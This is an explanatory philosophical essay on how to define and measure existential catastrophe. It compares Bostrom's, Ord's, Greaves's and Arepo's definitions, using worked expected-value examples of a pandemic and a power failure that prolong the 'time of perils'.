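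Michael Aird, who wrote the Convergence Analysis article, would define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. He calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. If civilisation recovers but achieves only nine-tenths of what the old one would have achieved, the loss falls into this second category, because it is permanent but much too small for Aird or Ord to call existential.

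Aird also concludes that an existential catastrophe doesn't have to be a single, sudden event. Ord writes that people might all but lock in a climate disaster now although its worst effects come much later, and he would date the catastrophe to the point of no return. An existential catastrophe doesn't even have to look like a disaster. If humanity could achieve far more than it has so far, irrevocably giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately but may lose most of what adult life could have offered.

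Even if a catastrophe can unfold over centuries, this does not strengthen the case for counting the pandemic as existential. One could describe the pandemic, the dangerous century and the final war as a single slow catastrophe that ends in extinction, but the point of no return would still come late in the sequence. When the pandemic ends, humanity has a four-in-five chance of surviving the added century, so very little has been locked in. If the same pandemic were followed by a peaceful century, nobody would call that sequence existential.

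### Prolonged danger as a risk factor

Writers who deny that Cases A and B are existential catastrophes still need a way to describe the harm. Ord's term is "existential risk factor", meaning something that raises existential risk. The reference entry *Existential risk factor*, which cites *The Precipice*, calls something that lowers the risk an "existential security factor". Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which he has said could be adding at least as much existential risk as all natural hazards combined.

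On this view, the pandemic in Case A matters because it makes a later catastrophe more likely. With two dangerous centuries remaining, humanity has a 36% chance of destroying itself before it reaches safety. The pandemic raises this to 49%, an increase of 13 percentage points. The power failure in Case B raises it to 77%, an increase of 41 points. A person deciding how much to spend on prevention can multiply each increase by the chance that the disaster happens. If a pandemic like the one in Case A had a 10% chance of happening, that possibility would add about 1.3 percentage points to existential risk.

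Distinguishing the risk factor from the catastrophe also prevents double counting. If the pandemic and the war that follows it both qualified as existential catastrophes, adding their probabilities would count the same lost future twice.

Whether a disaster counts as a risk factor can depend on the period over which people measure risk. Ord gives his estimates for the next hundred years. In Case A, the danger is 20% in each of the next two centuries, with or without the pandemic. The pandemic adds a third dangerous century, which an estimate for the next hundred years leaves out, so by that measure the pandemic isn't a risk factor. The power failure in Case B would count as one, because the danger doubles as soon as the added time begins. The concept of a risk factor therefore covers prolonged danger only if people measure risk over the whole time of perils.

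### What "threatens" might cover

Bostrom's 2013 sentence defines an existential risk, and Greaves had to adapt it slightly to define an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's verb, "threatens", can be read another way. Perhaps a disaster that leaves humanity exposed for an extra century already "threatens" extinction and is therefore an existential risk. Beckstead called the definition "neutral" on whether events that kill hundreds of millions of people are existential risks, and one of the main purposes of his post was to explore the possibility that they are.

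Bostrom's treatment of probability gives this reading some support. In 2002 he wrote that a risk exists whenever people have reason to assign some probability to a bad outcome, even if that outcome later turns out to have been impossible. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. By that standard, a pandemic followed by an extra one-in-five chance of extinction would easily count as an existential risk.

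However, Bostrom wrote in the same article that a limited nuclear exchange, between India and Pakistan for instance, is not an existential risk because it "would not destroy or thwart humankind's potential permanently". Such a war could plausibly make the world more hostile and better armed for decades. If added danger afterwards were enough to make a disaster an existential risk, he should at least have considered that possibility. He seems to have had in mind only the war's direct effects, which also fits his 2002 wording, where the outcome "would" annihilate intelligent life or curtail its potential.

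Ord also uses the verb "threatens", and his concept of a risk factor is a reason to read it narrowly. If anything that made a later catastrophe more likely threatened humanity's potential, every risk factor would be an existential risk, and Ord wouldn't have needed a separate term. Bostrom's definition is less clear on this point, and Beckstead is fair to call it neutral. But even the broader reading would change only what counts as an existential risk and would leave the definition of an existential catastrophe the same.

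### A slight chance of escape

The permanence condition is hard to apply when recovery is possible but very unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. The takeover seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any other. But if it counts as one and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss of potential was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary".

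Greaves develops the objection with the example of a dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. She then considers what "potential" means. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible, a reading that Ord mentions in a note. But Greaves argues that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. A person who skips a party may never meet the partner they would have met there, but the two could still meet some other way. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back, atom by atom. On this reading, humanity's potential hardly ever falls, and the dictatorship would not have reduced it, so there would be no existential catastrophes.

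The obvious reply is to count only realistic possibilities. Greaves answers that whether a possibility is realistic depends on its probability. Once probabilities are taken into account, she thinks humanity's potential is best understood as the expected value of the future. Under that definition, an event can be an existential catastrophe even if a good outcome remains possible.

In a note, Ord mentions another reading, on which potential is how well things would be expected to go if humanity acted as well as it could. This reading would suit people who deny that Case A is an existential catastrophe. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that human action causes the greatest risks and can also address them. If so, a humanity acting at its best would face a risk far below 20% in the added century, and the pandemic would remove very little potential. Greaves rejects this reading too, because it also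 excludes disasters that should count. A permanent dictatorship is terrible because people can't be expected to act in the best possible way, so a definition that assumes they will do so fails to count it.

Ord did not choose between these readings, and wrote that he was deliberately not defining how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Five years before *The Precipice*, he and Cotton-Barratt had recommended a definition based on expected value. In the book he returned to a definition based on potential and used a vague threshold to deal with the escape problem. Under that threshold, a remote chance of recovery doesn't stop a collapse from being existential, and presumably the same is true of a remote chance of escape from a dictatorship.

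This reply works for Greaves's dictatorship, and it does not change the verdict on Case A, because an 80% chance of surviving the added century is not remote. It works less well for longer setbacks. With a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving a setback of 21 centuries. With a 40% risk, it would have about the same chance of surviving one of nine centuries. The survivors of such a disaster would have the same odds as the people under the dictatorship, and it is hard to see why only the dictatorship should count as an existential catastrophe. A good future remains possible but very unlikely in both cases, which counts against a defender who says that the dictatorship has already closed off the good futures while the survivors are only in danger of losing them.

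Someone who accepts that comparison can no longer claim that humanity always keeps its potential if it is able to recover. Case A still does not count as an existential catastrophe under any threshold Ord could have meant. Case B probably does not either, because the chance of surviving the added time is 36%, which is more than "very little". But these verdicts now depend on the size of that chance, and a setback several times as long would count as an existential catastrophe.

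## The view that it is one when most expected value is lost

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition that takes into account how likely a good future still is. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Under this definition, humanity can suffer an existential catastrophe and still have some chance of a good future, provided that chance has fallen far enough.

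They use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world, which is as open-ended as Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development". Greaves, in a 2024 paper in *The Monist*, makes the definition more exact by specifying the expected value of the future of humanity. She measures this value by what immediate, painless extinction would remove. The pleasures of aliens whom humans will never meet don't count, because human extinction would not affect them. Since the measure is a difference between two outcomes, there is also no need to decide which possible world has a value of exactly zero.

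### How large the loss has to be

Greaves writes the condition as an inequality. In slightly simpler notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if:

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

E(V) is the expected value as things stand, E_C(V) is the expected value if C happens, and E_X(V) is the expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens. The bracket on the right is the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss an event must cause to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

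In the earlier example, where two dangerous centuries remain before a much safer period, the future is worth about 641 centuries of human existence, and extinction would remove all of them. To be an existential catastrophe, a disaster has to remove more than 320 of them if the threshold α is 50%, or 577 if α is 90%. The pandemic in Case A removes 127, or 20%, so it is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The power failure in Case B removes 409, or 64%, so it is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold.

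At a 40% risk per century, a setback of about 136 years would remove half of the future's expected value, and one of about 450 years would remove nine-tenths. Case B's setback lasts two hundred years, so it falls between these thresholds.

Greaves says that people who don't think expected value is the right way to weigh uncertain outcomes can still use the inequality by substituting whatever measure they prefer. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would find a loss larger than 20% in Case A, because the pandemic makes the worst outcome more likely.

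### Judging by what actually happens

Greaves also considers a definition without the word "expected", on which an existential catastrophe is an event that actually brings about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On this definition, whether the power failure in Case B was an existential catastrophe depends on what happens afterwards. If humanity survives the two added centuries and reaches existential security, the power failure was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity's long future starts two hundred years late and loses almost none of its value. But if a war during the added time kills everyone, and humanity would otherwise have reached security, then the power failure was an existential catastrophe because it led to the loss of nearly all that value.

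Since the loss is nearly all or nothing, it hardly matters whether α is 50% or 90%. Case B turns out to be an existential catastrophe only if humanity dies out during the added time and would have survived the two dangerous centuries it faced anyway. Each of these has a probability of 64%, so if they are independent, the chance of both is 41%. For Case A, the chance is 13%. The disasters raise existential risk by the same amounts, in percentage points. A person who judges by actual results can therefore agree with everyone else about how much it is worth spending to prevent a disaster like Case B.

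The drawback is that nobody can apply the definition when the disaster happens, and it may not be possible to apply it afterwards either. If the war comes, any surviving historians would still have to know whether humanity would have survived without the power failure.

Greaves thinks the definition reasonable, but worries that it counts too many events as existential catastrophes, including a good deed that happens to lead to a dictatorship. One remedy is to count only losses that follow predictably from the event, or that would still have followed if circumstances had been slightly different. But a definition that depends on what people could have predicted is already close to one based on expected value, and she suggests that using expected value directly may be more natural.

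The same distinction came up in an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report. One reader asked for an example of a past existential catastrophe, and another suggested the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano, saying that only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans had survived it. Scientists dispute that the eruption had such an effect. The first reader doubted that most of the expected value had been lost, given the state of the modern world. The other replied that expected value is always about the future, so if extinction was very likely at the time, most of the expected value was lost then, whatever happened later. The first reader conceded the point.

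### A fatal plague after the power failure

Suppose humanity survives the first added century in Case B, and a plague then kills everyone. The table shows how the expected value of the future changes over these events.

| Moment | Expected value of the future, in centuries | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Before the power failure | 641 | 100% |
| Just after the power failure | 232 | 36% |
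| After surviving one added century | 385 | 60% |
| After the plague | 0 | 0% |

The power failure removes 409 expected centuries. Surviving the first century restores 153 of them, because only one added dangerous century remains, and the plague then removes 385. The net loss is 641 centuries, and subtracting the 153 restored centuries avoids counting any part of the future twice.

If the plague had struck right after the power failure, it would have removed only 232 centuries. If it had struck at the end of the second added century, it would have removed all 641, because by then the survivors' prospects would have been as good as before the power failure. The power failure removes 409 centuries in every version.

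At the 50% threshold, both events are existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise count two existential catastrophes if a totalitarian takeover leaves humanity a slight chance of escape and something later destroys that chance.

At the 90% threshold, only the plague qualifies. It always passes the test, however little value remained, because the inequality compares each loss with the expected value just before it. If earlier disasters had already reduced the future to a hundredth of its original value, an event that removed the last hundredth would still be an existential catastrophe, although the power failure in Case B removes 64 times as much. The number of existential catastrophes in a sequence is therefore a poor measure of the total damage.

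If people judge by actual results instead, they may have to attribute the full loss to each event. Suppose humanity would have reached security if either the power failure or the plague hadn't happened. Each event was then necessary for humanity to lose its long future.

### Causing danger and revealing it

The estimate of humanity's chances may fall after a pandemic because the pandemic has made the world more dangerous, or because people have learned that the world was already more dangerous than they thought. In his Nelson Mandela Lecture of July 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated a comparison of COVID-19 to an X-ray that revealed "fractures in the fragile skeleton of the societies we have built". He also said in the lecture that the pandemic had set back whole regions by years in their progress against poverty. Only the setback is harm that the pandemic did, since the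 fractures already existed.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition relies on the word "causes" to separate these effects, and Greaves's relies on "brings about". Suppose people think civilisation is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 90% chance of reaching existential security, or fragile, with a 10% chance. Their overall estimate of the chance of reaching security is then 50%. A pandemic now overwhelms hospitals and supply chains in most countries, an event that is nine times as likely if civilisation is fragile. People should become 90% sure that it is fragile, and their estimate of the chance of reaching security should fall to 18%. That is a drop of 64%, the same as in Case B, even if the pandemic has done no lasting damage.

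The calculation uses conditioning, the ordinary method of learning from evidence. A person discards every possibility in which the pandemic doesn't happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss comes up heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, though the first toss has no effect on the second. If "brings about" means conditioning, a pandemic can be an existential catastrophe just by being evidence of a worse future, even if it doesn't cause that future.

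Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging. For each possibility, a person asks what would happen if the pandemic struck, and leaves unchanged everything that the pandemic wouldn't affect. A sturdy civilisation remains sturdy and a fragile one remains fragile, each with a probability of one half. The estimate stays at 50%, and the loss is zero. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves that in causal models without loops, imaging gives the same probabilities as an intervention from outside. It is as if someone had reached into the world and started the pandemic regardless of the conditions that usually lead to one. (The conditioning in Huber's title is on more information than the bare fact that the event occurred.)

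Suppose the pandemic also adds a century with a 20% danger, as in Case A. Imaging lowers the estimate from 50% to 40%, a relative loss of 20%, which is the harm the pandemic causes. Conditioning lowers it from 50% to 14.4%, a relative loss of 71%. Someone who used conditioning with a threshold of 50% would call this pandemic an existential catastrophe, although most of the drop comes from evidence that the prospects were already worse than estimated.

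Greaves makes the same point with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people hope to overthrow it. Only its inner circle knows that powerful AI has made its rule permanent. If the public later discovers this, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe under conditioning. It does not count as one under imaging, because it doesn't make the regime any more permanent.

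Greaves admits that one could accept the first verdict without wasting effort on preventing discoveries, because people generally can't make bad news less likely without also giving up their chance of good news. One reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report still saw an absurdity in the verdict, since it seemed to imply that people should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

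The choice between conditioning and imaging resembles the dispute in decision theory over Newcomb's problem. A person may take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Conditioning favours taking one box, because that choice is good evidence that the box contains the million. Imaging favours taking both, because the prediction has already been made and the choice can't change it. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. But even someone who would take one box can use imaging to assess the pandemic, because the question there is how the pandemic affected humanity's prospects, which is a question about causes.

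A different solution is to use objective chances, meaning probabilities that don't depend on anyone's evidence. If civilisation was fragile all along, its chance of reaching security was 10% before the pandemic, and a pandemic that only reveals this fragility leaves the chance at 10%. If the pandemic also adds a dangerous century, the chance falls to 8%, again a loss of a fifth.

Greaves has in mind the chances people use in describing the world on a larger scale, such as the one-in-two chance of heads from a fair coin. These can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the future that actually happens had a probability of 1 from the start, and no event could change it. John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and it seems such an estimate could be right or wrong even in a deterministic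 world. But biology, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels and may give different chances. Greaves therefore leans towards imaging with evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities that a person's evidence supports.

Evidential probabilities raise a separate problem for disasters that people already know about. A year after the power failure in Case B, everyone's evidence includes it, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the probabilities, and the calculated loss is zero. Greaves replies that whether the power failure was an existential catastrophe depends on the evidence people had before it. The same puzzle arises in theories of how evidence supports a scientific hypothesis, because scientists often knew the evidence long before anyone thought of the hypothesis. She expects a solution in one area to work in the other.

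### Where to put the threshold

Any exact value of α will separate disasters that are almost identical. If the danger in Case B were 30% a century, the power failure would remove 51% of the future's expected value and pass the lower threshold, but at 29% it would remove just under half and fall short. Nobody could measure the danger that precisely. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson points out the same feature in a more general definition of catastrophe, under which an outcome that only just counts as a catastrophe would stop counting if it were even slightly better.

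Greaves accepts this vagueness. She says the idea of an existential catastrophe is itself vague, so a definition of it should be vague in the same way. That seems right for borderline cases, but 50% and 90% are far apart, and Case B is not close to either. Writers who disagree about Case B may simply have chosen different thresholds. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 forum post, counted a permanent change as an existential catastrophe if it left the future less than 10% as good as it would have been, which is in effect a threshold of 90%.

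Whether a disaster counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how people divide history into events. Suppose that two power failures fifty years apart each set humanity back by one century, with a 40% danger in each added century. Each removes 40% of the expected value at the time, so neither is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Together they remove 64%, as in Case B. Stefánsson discusses a similar problem, comparing a train accident in Austria that killed 155 people with a hundred road accidents that together kill as many. Whether the road accidents amount to a catastrophe depends on whether one counts them as a single outcome, which he suggests is natural when the deaths all result from one decision, such as raising the speed limit. By the same reasoning, two power failures that resulted from one decision to install faulty equipment everywhere could count as one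 existential catastrophe.

### Whose probabilities

People with different evidence can reach different verdicts on the same disaster. Someone who put the danger in each of Case B's added centuries at 10% instead of 40% would calculate a loss of only 19% of expected value. Greaves accepts that whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on the evaluator, and leaves open whether the evaluator should be the person speaking or humanity as a whole.

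Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which would not vary from person to person. In the online discussion, one of them explained that this was so that discovering bad news would not count as a catastrophe, and described an objective probability as something like an average over many hypothetical observers. A reader objected that averaging subjective opinions doesn't produce anything objective. The reply was that, to define existential risk, one could just imagine an outside observer who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed". This is workable, but people will disagree about what such an observer would believe, especially about whether a safe period is coming.

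That disagreement matters less than one might expect. Suppose someone is certain that the danger will stay at 20% a century forever, so that the future is worth only four centuries. The pandemic in Case A removes none of that value, because it only delays a safety that would never have come. The power failure in Case B doubles the danger for two centuries, which lowers the value of the future from 4 centuries to 2.4. That is a loss of 40%, too small to be an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

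But suppose this person is only 90% sure, and gives the other 10% to the more hopeful view that safety will arrive after two dangerous centuries. The future's expected value is then about 68 centuries, and 95% of that comes from the hopeful view. Case A removes 19% of the total and Case B removes 63%, almost the same shares as before. With these numbers, Case B stays above the 50% threshold unless the probability of the hopeful view falls below about 0.5%.

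Some people will take this as a reason to distrust expected value. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report objected that a small chance of something enormously good can dominate the calculation, so an event that merely removed that chance would count as an existential catastrophe. Another reader replied that Bostrom has just this situation in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but losing it would be a disaster even if billions of people went on living good lives. This reply is convincing when the chance is one in ten, but harder to accept when it is one in two hundred and the figures for the safe future are guesses.

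The result also depends on how likely people thought the disaster was. The inequality compares the expected value if the disaster happens with the expected value beforehand, which already allows for the possibility of the disaster. If people thought Case B had a 50% chance of happening, their estimate of the future's value would already be lower, and the disaster would remove only 47% of the remaining expected value. Greaves notes that an event which is almost certain to happen can't reduce expected value by much. With a threshold of 50%, Case B stops being an existential catastrophe once people think it more than about 44% likely. It seems wrong that a disaster should stop counting as an existential catastrophe because people expected it. Comparing the expected value with the disaster to the expected value without it would avoid this, but would require a small change to Greaves's formula.

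### Surviving the added danger

If humanity survives both added centuries in Case B, the expected value of its future rises back from 232 centuries to 641. This seems to count against calling the power failure an existential catastrophe, since the survivors' prospects are as good as they were before it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer that a loss can be real even if a later gain makes up for it. They call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Their examples include the origin of life, and they would also count an escape from a totalitarian regime that had seemed almost inescapable. People who escaped would have had an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves thinks this captures both why it was worth doing almost anything to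 prevent the takeover and why the takeover turned out less badly than anyone had reason to expect.

The survivors of Case B gain 409 centuries, which is more than the whole value of the future just after the power failure. By Greaves's measure, that is large enough for an existential eucatastrophe. It is less clear that the name fits, because surviving those two centuries is mostly a matter of nobody destroying the world, rather than an event like escaping a dictatorship. The gain is also gradual. If the danger is spread evenly, each year that humanity survives raises the expected value of its future by about 0.5%.

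The recovery doesn't change the earlier verdict, whether or not it has a name. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette is as healthy as before, but having to play was still terrible.

### Whether the loss has to be permanent

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss of expected value to be "permanent". She includes this condition to exclude cases like the sadist's, whose crimes leave the centuries after 2200 unharmed. Vasco Grilo, in a 2024 forum post on Greaves's paper, welcomed the condition because it would also exclude human extinction if another intelligent species later evolved. But if a successor species were likely to do as well as humanity, the expected value of the future would already include what it might achieve, so the loss might be too small to count even without the condition.

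It is uncertain whether the condition makes a difference in Case B. The power failure takes away a chance of survival, but the survivors regain it if they live long enough, so whether the loss is permanent depends on when one assesses the probabilities.

On the evidence available just after the power failure, the chance that anyone will be alive in the year 5000, or at any other date after the time of perils, is 64% lower than it would have been without the failure. Greaves describes the typical existential catastrophe as one that depresses expected welfare "across the whole of the future of humanity's (possible) existence". The loss in Case B fits this description, unlike the loss from the sadist's crimes.

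If one updates the probabilities as time passes, the loss in Case B lasts only as long as the added danger. For people who survive that period, the expected value of the future is 641 centuries again. But then the power failure is an existential catastrophe only if humanity does not survive the period, which nobody can know in advance. The definition would again depend on actual results. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would also stop counting as an existential catastrophe if it fell, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord turned to expected value because of this problem.

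Greaves discusses two readings of "permanent", one that values the future from a fixed date and one that values it from each later date. She doesn't say whether the probabilities should also change. Keeping them fixed fits better with the rest of her definition, in which she judges an event by the evidence available when it happens. If they are fixed, a lost chance of survival can be a permanent loss even for people who turn out to survive, and the power failure in Case B remains an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold.

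## The view that the loss should be measured and not classified

People who define existential catastrophe differently reach different verdicts on Case B, but they can agree that the power failure cuts humanity's chance of reaching existential security from 64% to 23%. Some writers think that once we know this, deciding whether the power failure counts as an existential catastrophe adds nothing.

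Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, argues for this view. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the very distant future, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk.) The argument begins with Ord's use of "unrecoverable" for a dystopia that must end some day but leaves humanity much more likely to collapse or die out than to flourish. Most of the harm in this case comes from the early extinction that follows, and "unrecoverable" means only that a good outcome has become improbable. But if the word describes a probability, it applies in some degree to every setback. A dictatorship might leave humanity 1% of its former chance of a good outcome, while Case B leaves 36% and Case A leaves 80%. Arepo would keep separate categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, and drop them for things that differ mainly in size, like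 mountains and hills.

Arepo also doubts that a dividing line would be useful. A disaster well past the line may be very unlikely or almost impossible to prevent, while a lesser one may be likely and easy to prevent, so a person choosing between them has to estimate expected value anyway. It is also unclear which side of the line humanity is on now, because on some pessimistic assumptions the chance of a great future is already so low that the present world would count as unrecoverable.

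The term "recovery" has a similar problem. Writers use it variously to mean regaining industry, modern technology, or a space programme that could lead to settlements elsewhere. A rebuilt society might also mix old and new technology, making it hard to say when it had caught up. Arepo thinks the important question is whether civilisation would reach the stars, not whether it would reinvent the iPhone.

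Finally, Arepo objects to the habit of sorting disasters by size. One common standard for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic damage. People who focus on events above such a threshold assume that deadlier events do more long-term harm. That is plainly true of extinction, but the assumption needs an argument for smaller disasters.

### Extinction as the unit

Arepo proposed a replacement for the label in *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, which gives the cost of each disaster as a fraction of the cost of extinction. "Flourishing" here means becoming a stable civilisation spread over many stars, and Arepo treats extinction as the loss of humanity's whole chance of flourishing. The cost of any other disaster is then:

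cost = 1 − (chance of flourishing after the disaster ÷ chance of flourishing without it)

If almost all the value of the future depends on flourishing, this quantity equals the share lost. The loss is 0.2 of an extinction in Case A and 0.64 in Case B. Arepo compares the unit to the disability-adjusted life year, which health economists use to put illnesses and early deaths on one scale. The scale can go above 1 if it also measures how good the future would be, because a disaster that led to a future of vast suffering would be worse than extinction. Anything that improves humanity's prospects counts as a negative loss.

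Arepo splits the chance of flourishing after a disaster into the chance of recovering and the chance of flourishing once recovered. Researchers have written a good deal about recovery but almost nothing about the chance of flourishing afterward. Arepo suspects they assume that the hard part is over once people have rebuilt, since humanity has already shown that it can be done. In the argument from a longer time of perils, all the loss comes from a lower chance of flourishing after recovery.

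Arepo writes that on this approach "nothing and everything is an existential risk". A disaster short of extinction always leaves humanity some chance of a flourishing future, so it never strictly destroys humanity's potential, but any setback lowers that chance a little and so counts as an existential risk. The paradox is deliberate, and it follows from measuring the loss in probabilities without choosing a threshold.

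### What the calculators do

Arepo also built two calculators for estimating these losses. The simpler one runs on a web page and uses the "cyclical" model, in which prospects don't worsen from one collapse to the next. For each state of civilisation, such as preindustrial life or the time of perils, the user enters the probability of moving to each other state. The calculator then gives the chance of eventually reaching other stars from each state.

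In one early set of Arepo's guesses, the chance is 52% from the present time of perils and 23% from a preindustrial state. A collapse to preindustrial life therefore lowers the chance by 29 percentage points, which is 56% of the loss from extinction. Settling a second planet raises the chance to 78%, a gain half as large as the loss from extinction.

The full calculator is a computer program that needs about 65 numbers. Most of them set how the yearly chance of each change varies as technology advances or people settle more planets. Unlike the simple version, the full version can represent setbacks within the time of perils. The user has to decide how much more likely small setbacks are than large ones, and Arepo found no fully satisfactory way to do this. One option makes setbacks of more than a few years implausibly rare, another makes them implausibly common, and a third averages the two.

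The table shows some results from the full calculator. The first two columns use Arepo's pessimistic and optimistic assumptions, and the third uses estimates by David Denkenberger, who co-founded the disaster-resilience organisation ALLFED.

| Event | Arepo, pessimistic | Arepo, optimistic | Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to a preindustrial state | 44% of extinction | 17% | 27% |
| Collapse to an early industrial state | 35% | 2% | 9% |
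| War between great powers without nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 0.15% | 0.19% |

The estimated loss from the war is so small because Arepo represented the war only as lost technological progress. The same scale can measure the loss of a single life. On the pessimistic assumptions, saving one person is worth about five trillionths as much as preventing extinction.

Arepo admits that the inputs are guesses and warns people not to take any single result too seriously. The case for using them is that people already rely on such guesses without stating them. A donor who pays only for work against extinction is assuming that the same money would do less for the long-term future if spent on preventing smaller disasters. The calculators let people see which assumptions support that choice. They are weakest on artificial intelligence, which Arepo did not include as a separate factor because its danger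 might come once and be settled quickly, rather than recur in each new civilisation.

### How likely a disaster has to be

Once we have estimated how much of the future's value a disaster would remove, we can set priorities mostly by multiplying that share by the disaster's probability. A disaster that removes a share L of the future's value matters as much as extinction if it is 1/L times as likely. In Case A, where L = 20%, the disaster has to be five times as likely. In Case B, it has to be about 1.6 times as likely. If the chance of a sudden extinction this century were 1%, a 5% chance of the pandemic or a 1.6% chance of the power failure would be equally serious.

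The same rule applies to spending. Suppose one programme would cut the chance of Case A by two percentage points, and another at the same price would cut the chance of immediate extinction by 0.3 points. The first saves 0.4% of the future's expected value and the second saves 0.3%, so the first is the better buy, even though under most definitions only the second reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe.

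People who classify Case A as a risk factor can reach the same answer, because it adds 13 percentage points to existential risk, about a fifth of the 64 that immediate extinction would add.

In his post for GiveWell, Beckstead argued against concentrating almost exclusively on events that kill everyone, which he called "level 2", and neglecting "level 1" events that kill hundreds of millions. He gave no figures. Under the break-even rule, if a level 1 pandemic is fifty times as likely as a level 2 pandemic, the two contribute equally to the total risk when the level 1 pandemic removes 2% of the future's value on average. A small chance of permanent stagnation could produce an average loss that large, even if the pandemic did not prolong the time of perils.

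Beckstead concluded that for almost every hazard the total risk from level 1 events was "at least in the same ballpark" as the total from level 2 events. His examples were pandemics, nuclear weapons, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. He saw essentially no chance that a geomagnetic storm could kill everyone, so any long-term danger from storms comes from events like the power failure in Case B. He made a possible exception of advanced AI because he thought extinction might be about as likely there as a lesser catastrophe. In that case, the lesser catastrophe would not be frequent enough to make up for the smaller loss it causes.

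Carl Shulman agreed with Beckstead about the totals, but commented that the totals do not show where extra effort would do the most good. Governments and other institutions mostly give extinction no special priority. There was almost no scientific literature on nuclear winter or the most extreme climate scenarios, so some cheap ways to reduce the worst risks might remain. Beckstead replied that level 1 events seemed about as neglected. Engineered pandemics, for instance, received much less attention than natural ones at either level. He thought Shulman's point applied best to disaster shelters, though his own earlier research had found only limited scope for more of them.

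### Deaths now and losses later

An economic model helps separate how much a disaster matters from how much good another dollar would do. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, suppose that governments care only about people alive today and divide their safety budget so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. They then consider a donor who cares about the whole future and has a little extra money to spend.

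Suppose the donor is choosing between preventing the pandemic in Case A and preventing extinction. Extinction kills four times as many people as the pandemic. If the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of present lives, it must reduce the chance of the pandemic four times as much as the chance of extinction. Preventing the pandemic saves a fifth as much of the future. Four times a fifth is 0.8, so the donor's dollar does 80% as much good against the pandemic as against extinction.

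The percentage of the future that a disaster removes, divided by the percentage of living people it kills, is what Alexandrie and Eden call the "long-term value ratio". For extinction, the ratio is 1. If the power failure in Case B killed 5% of the world's population, its ratio would be 64 divided by 5, or nearly 13. The model gives more weight to disasters that kill relatively few people and do great long-term harm, because a short-sighted government would neglect them.

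Alexandrie and Eden do not discuss the time of perils. They are interested in whether the population would grow back, which depends on how many children the survivors have. They consider three theories:

- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A disaster that kills a quarter of humanity leaves the population a quarter smaller for as long as the norms last, and the ratio is 1.
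- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children until the numbers recover, and the ratio is below 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, higher wages after a disaster let people afford more children but also make time away from work more expensive. With Alexandrie and Eden's figures, the second effect wins after any disaster that kills more than about 13% of people, and the population ends up even smaller than the deaths alone would make it.

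The outlook for recovery is worse if a disaster destroys buildings and machines along with people. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all capital. Each survivor has the same wage and wealth as before, so survivors have no economic reason to have larger families, and the population remains half of what it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie adds that even in the Malthusian model, the population does not recover if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

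This loss would come on top of the loss from added danger. If the population stayed a quarter smaller forever after the pandemic in Case A, and the value of the future depended on how many people lived in it, the pandemic would remove 40% of that value instead of 20%. But a theory of modern family life may not hold forever. Alexandrie and Eden accept that resources might limit the population again in the distant future, and that new technology could transform reproduction. If either happens, a quarter fewer people now might make very little difference to the population a million years later.

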